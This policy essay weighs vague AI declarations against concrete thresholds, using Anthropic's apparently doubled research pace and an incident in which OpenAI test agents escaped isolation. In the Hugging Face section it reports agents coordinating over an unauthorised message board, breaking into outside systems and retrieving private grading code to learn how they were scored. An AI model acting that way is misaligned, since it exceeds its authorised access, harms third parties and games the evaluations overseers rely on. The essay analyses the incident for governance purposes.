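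Doubling progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' output. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that researchers' work and compute for experiments matter equally, so the speed-up in work has to be the square of the speed-up in methods. If methods must improve two to three times as fast, researchers must work four to nine times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find, which brings her estimate of the required speed-up in work to about ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times, though METR considers the polls very loose evidence. A treaty that referred to "a doubling of AI research" without saying what doubles could be off by a factor of five or more.

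METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. In the assessment that it published on 5 November, most of the team concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The details come from Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026):

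| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| Anthropic's capability index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same index with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, this means that without AI it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that other factors, such as hiring, had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's progress before then had also been fairly slow, which may make the increase look larger than it is.

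These numbers are too uncertain to show whether the company had passed a threshold of exactly 2. The judgments of the people involved shifted over a few months:

- In August Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".
- On 5 November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not.
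- The next day Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.
- On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in an amendment to the company's share prospectus and no separate announcement.

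If Anthropic did cross the threshold in mid-July, almost four months passed before it said so. At double the old pace, that would be nearly eight months' worth of progress. An acceleration shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind it is finished, so it was sensible for Anthropic to count expected progress.

The drawback is that outsiders can't check an expectation. Zinner notes that Anthropic removed from METR's report most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic's worry about helping its competitors is reasonable for a company in a race, but its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Inspectors with a duty of secrecy, like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, could have read and compared the evidence for every company, though the public would still have had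 to trust them.

The outside reviews had some value even without a common standard. In May, METR (2026) found that the research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. By autumn, METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models and could make its own estimate.

### What the threshold required

Once Anthropic meets the threshold, its policy calls for ambitious security research, central records of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and internal testers who find more ways around its safeguards than outside bounty hunters do. The company must also publish reports on all this and submit them to an outside reviewer. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished the work on internal testers in October, almost three months early.

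These measures are useful, but they do not include slowing down. The policy's much stricter standard appears only among its recommendations for the industry. Under that standard, a developer would have to make a strong argument that even its own chief executive could not misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's promise to delay if it is in the lead might apply, but only with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. In its November filing, the company said it was still evaluating the implications.

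On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This shows that a company can hold back without a common rule. But a pause in general release doesn't stop a company from using new models itself, and the threshold is about what models do inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, still describes a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He asks for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

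A treaty that required every developer to stop at the same threshold would have taken the decision away from the company. But some of METR's estimates are above 2 and others are below it, so the treaty would also have needed a rule for inconclusive results.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its AI agents could attack computer systems, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. According to OpenAI, five agents also used other agents' work to run commands on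 the company's own research computers and retrieve private grading code.

None of the international AI declarations included instructions for what to do next. The Bletchley Declaration gave developers a general responsibility for safety. OpenAI had signed the Seoul commitments, which covered the company's own thresholds and did not oblige it to warn a victim or a government. The Council of Europe's AI convention places its duties on states and largely excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use.

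An older treaty, the 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, comes closer. It requires its members, including France and the United States, to criminalise entering a computer system intentionally and without right. Its drafters had human intruders in mind. A prosecutor would have to find a person who intended the break-in, which is difficult if the agents went beyond what their operators had authorised.

Not all three elements would have helped. A compute threshold would have made little difference, since nobody doubts that OpenAI is a frontier developer. California's SB 53 has such a threshold and still did not cover the break-in. Not every red line would have covered it either. Under the Beijing statement of 2024, lawyers could have argued for months about whether the break-in showed an ability to cause serious enough losses.

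A more useful clause would have been something like this:

> If an AI agent gains access to a computer outside its declared test network, the developer must stop the test at once and notify its own government and the computer's owner within 24 hours.

The facts METR found would trigger this clause without proof of harm or intent. The clause would not have prevented the break-in, because it applies only once an agent has escaped. To prevent it, an agreement would have needed a rule that outsiders check the isolation of a test network before a developer releases hundreds of agents trained to attack. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed the Paris Call four months later, but it only recognises the value of sharing alerts.

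### What the authorities did instead

Without a common trigger, each authority used the law it had. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the break-in. The Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court may eventually decide what safeguards would have been adequate, but its decision would cover only one company in one state.

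The US Federal Trade Commission instead used consumer protection law. It subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so a company's published safety promises may matter. If a company says that it isolates its tests and doesn't, that could be deception. A company that had promised nothing would be harder to accuse of deception, which unfortunately gives companies a reason to promise less.

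The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission's powers include fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, but it could use them only from 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the break-in.

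Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply at all, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. A company could say that this covers an evaluation in its own laboratory. But the article does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's computers were real-world systems. The company could reply that it never meant to test anything there. The exemption would also be harder to claim if the agents ran on a model already on sale in Europe.

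Legislators had a good reason for the exemption, which spares companies from seeking permission for every experiment. But they seem to have assumed that a model in a laboratory cannot hurt anyone outside the laboratory. An international agreement with the same exemption would rest on the same assumption.

The national responses have put pressure on companies in a way that no declaration did, and the threat of a fine or a lawsuit probably makes companies more careful in their next test. But the responses were slow, and the three authorities are asking different questions, so OpenAI could satisfy one without satisfying the others. California is asking whether OpenAI was careless, the Federal Trade Commission whether companies misled or mistreated consumers, and the European Commission how the companies contain their models.

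### Auditors first, standards later

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports the timetable the White House announced on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

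The auditors will therefore be in place up to a month before the standards. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules that somebody else wrote. Suppose an AI auditor finds in January that 40 employees can copy a model's weights without a colleague's approval. One auditor might call this normal and another reckless, and neither would have a standard by which to say that the company had failed.

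A one-month gap is not a serious problem in itself. Auditors need time to learn how a company works, and they can begin by checking whether it follows its own published rules. They might also tell the drafters which standards are practical.

The content of the standards matters more. Good internal controls would show who can access a model, who approved a training run and whether anyone recorded an incident, but they would not determine which models are too dangerous to release. A company could document its decisions perfectly and still release a model that triples the success rate of amateur weapon-makers.

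The accord is also voluntary. In October the White House and leading companies had released a related-sounding text, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation. Londono considers it in many ways a positive step but says it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

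Even so, the accord sets two deadlines, unlike the Paris Call. Google and Meta, which did not sign the Paris Call, have also agreed to the accord's timetable. Companies may find it easier to accept deadlines from their own government than principles from a group of foreign ones. If so, matching rules adopted by each country could be more promising than another summit text. However, the accord does not bind any Chinese developer, and an American company can tell its auditors to leave.

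### What the general declarations achieved

The clearest achievement is the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments at Bletchley asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a shared scientific assessment, and the panel has since produced an interim report and two full ones. Other surveys of AI risk would probably have appeared without the summit, but it is unlikely that so many governments would have backed one. Negotiators now have a common account of what evaluations can and can't show, which they would need to agree on a threshold.

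Government testing institutes are a more mixed case. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley summit. Governments agreed in Seoul to cooperate on testing research, and several of them formed an international network later that year. The British institute, which has since tested dozens of frontier systems, grew out of a taskforce that had started work months before Bletchley. The summit therefore did not create it, but gave it publicity, partners and perhaps access to companies that wanted to look cooperative.

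The declarations also deserve some credit for the companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, all before the Seoul summit. The companies that published frameworks in February 2025 are better evidence of the declarations' influence, because they published so close to the deadline.

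These frameworks changed what some companies did. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous biology questions, which it began using in May 2025. The company is judging its own policy, but the filters exist and outsiders have tried to get past them.

Legislators then turned the voluntary practice into law. Under SB 53, a large developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice have similar requirements. Anthropic says the principles behind the company frameworks helped inform these rules. Legislators can much more easily require what several companies already do. But the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, so Europe was going to regulate AI with or without the summits.

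Legislators who copy company frameworks tend to copy their gaps as well. SB 53 requires a developer to have thresholds but, like the Seoul commitments, lets it choose them. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, so it could drop its pledge to pause without changing the text that California enforces.

### The missing comparison

These cases don't show that vague texts caused the failures or contributed to the successes, because no group of frontier developers has worked under a definite international agreement during the same years for comparison. OpenAI's agents might have escaped even under a strict treaty. Anthropic might have abandoned its pledge even if its competitors had been bound, for instance because it still couldn't tell whether its models had crossed the biology threshold.

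Comparing companies that signed the Seoul commitments with those that didn't does little to show whether the commitments had an effect. A company that already planned to publish a framework would have found it easy to sign, so signatories would probably have done more for safety anyway. Comparing the years before and after a summit is no better, because models improved so quickly that companies would have changed their safety work regardless.

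The Seoul summit is a slightly better test because it produced two promises with the same deadline. Companies promised to publish their own thresholds before the Paris summit, and ministers promised to have proposals for shared thresholds ready for discussion. Many of the companies published theirs, but the final statement in Paris contained no shared thresholds, so a deadline alone can't be enough. The most likely explanation is that a company can write its own framework in a few months without anyone's consent, while ministers had to agree with one another. But the two groups also differed in staff, money and exposure to the press, and one summit is a very small sample.

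The White House accord may provide another comparison. From February 2027, six large companies should be working to common minimum standards that their competitors elsewhere have not accepted. If those six report more incidents than the others, their models may be more dangerous, or their auditors may just be detecting incidents that go unnoticed at other companies.
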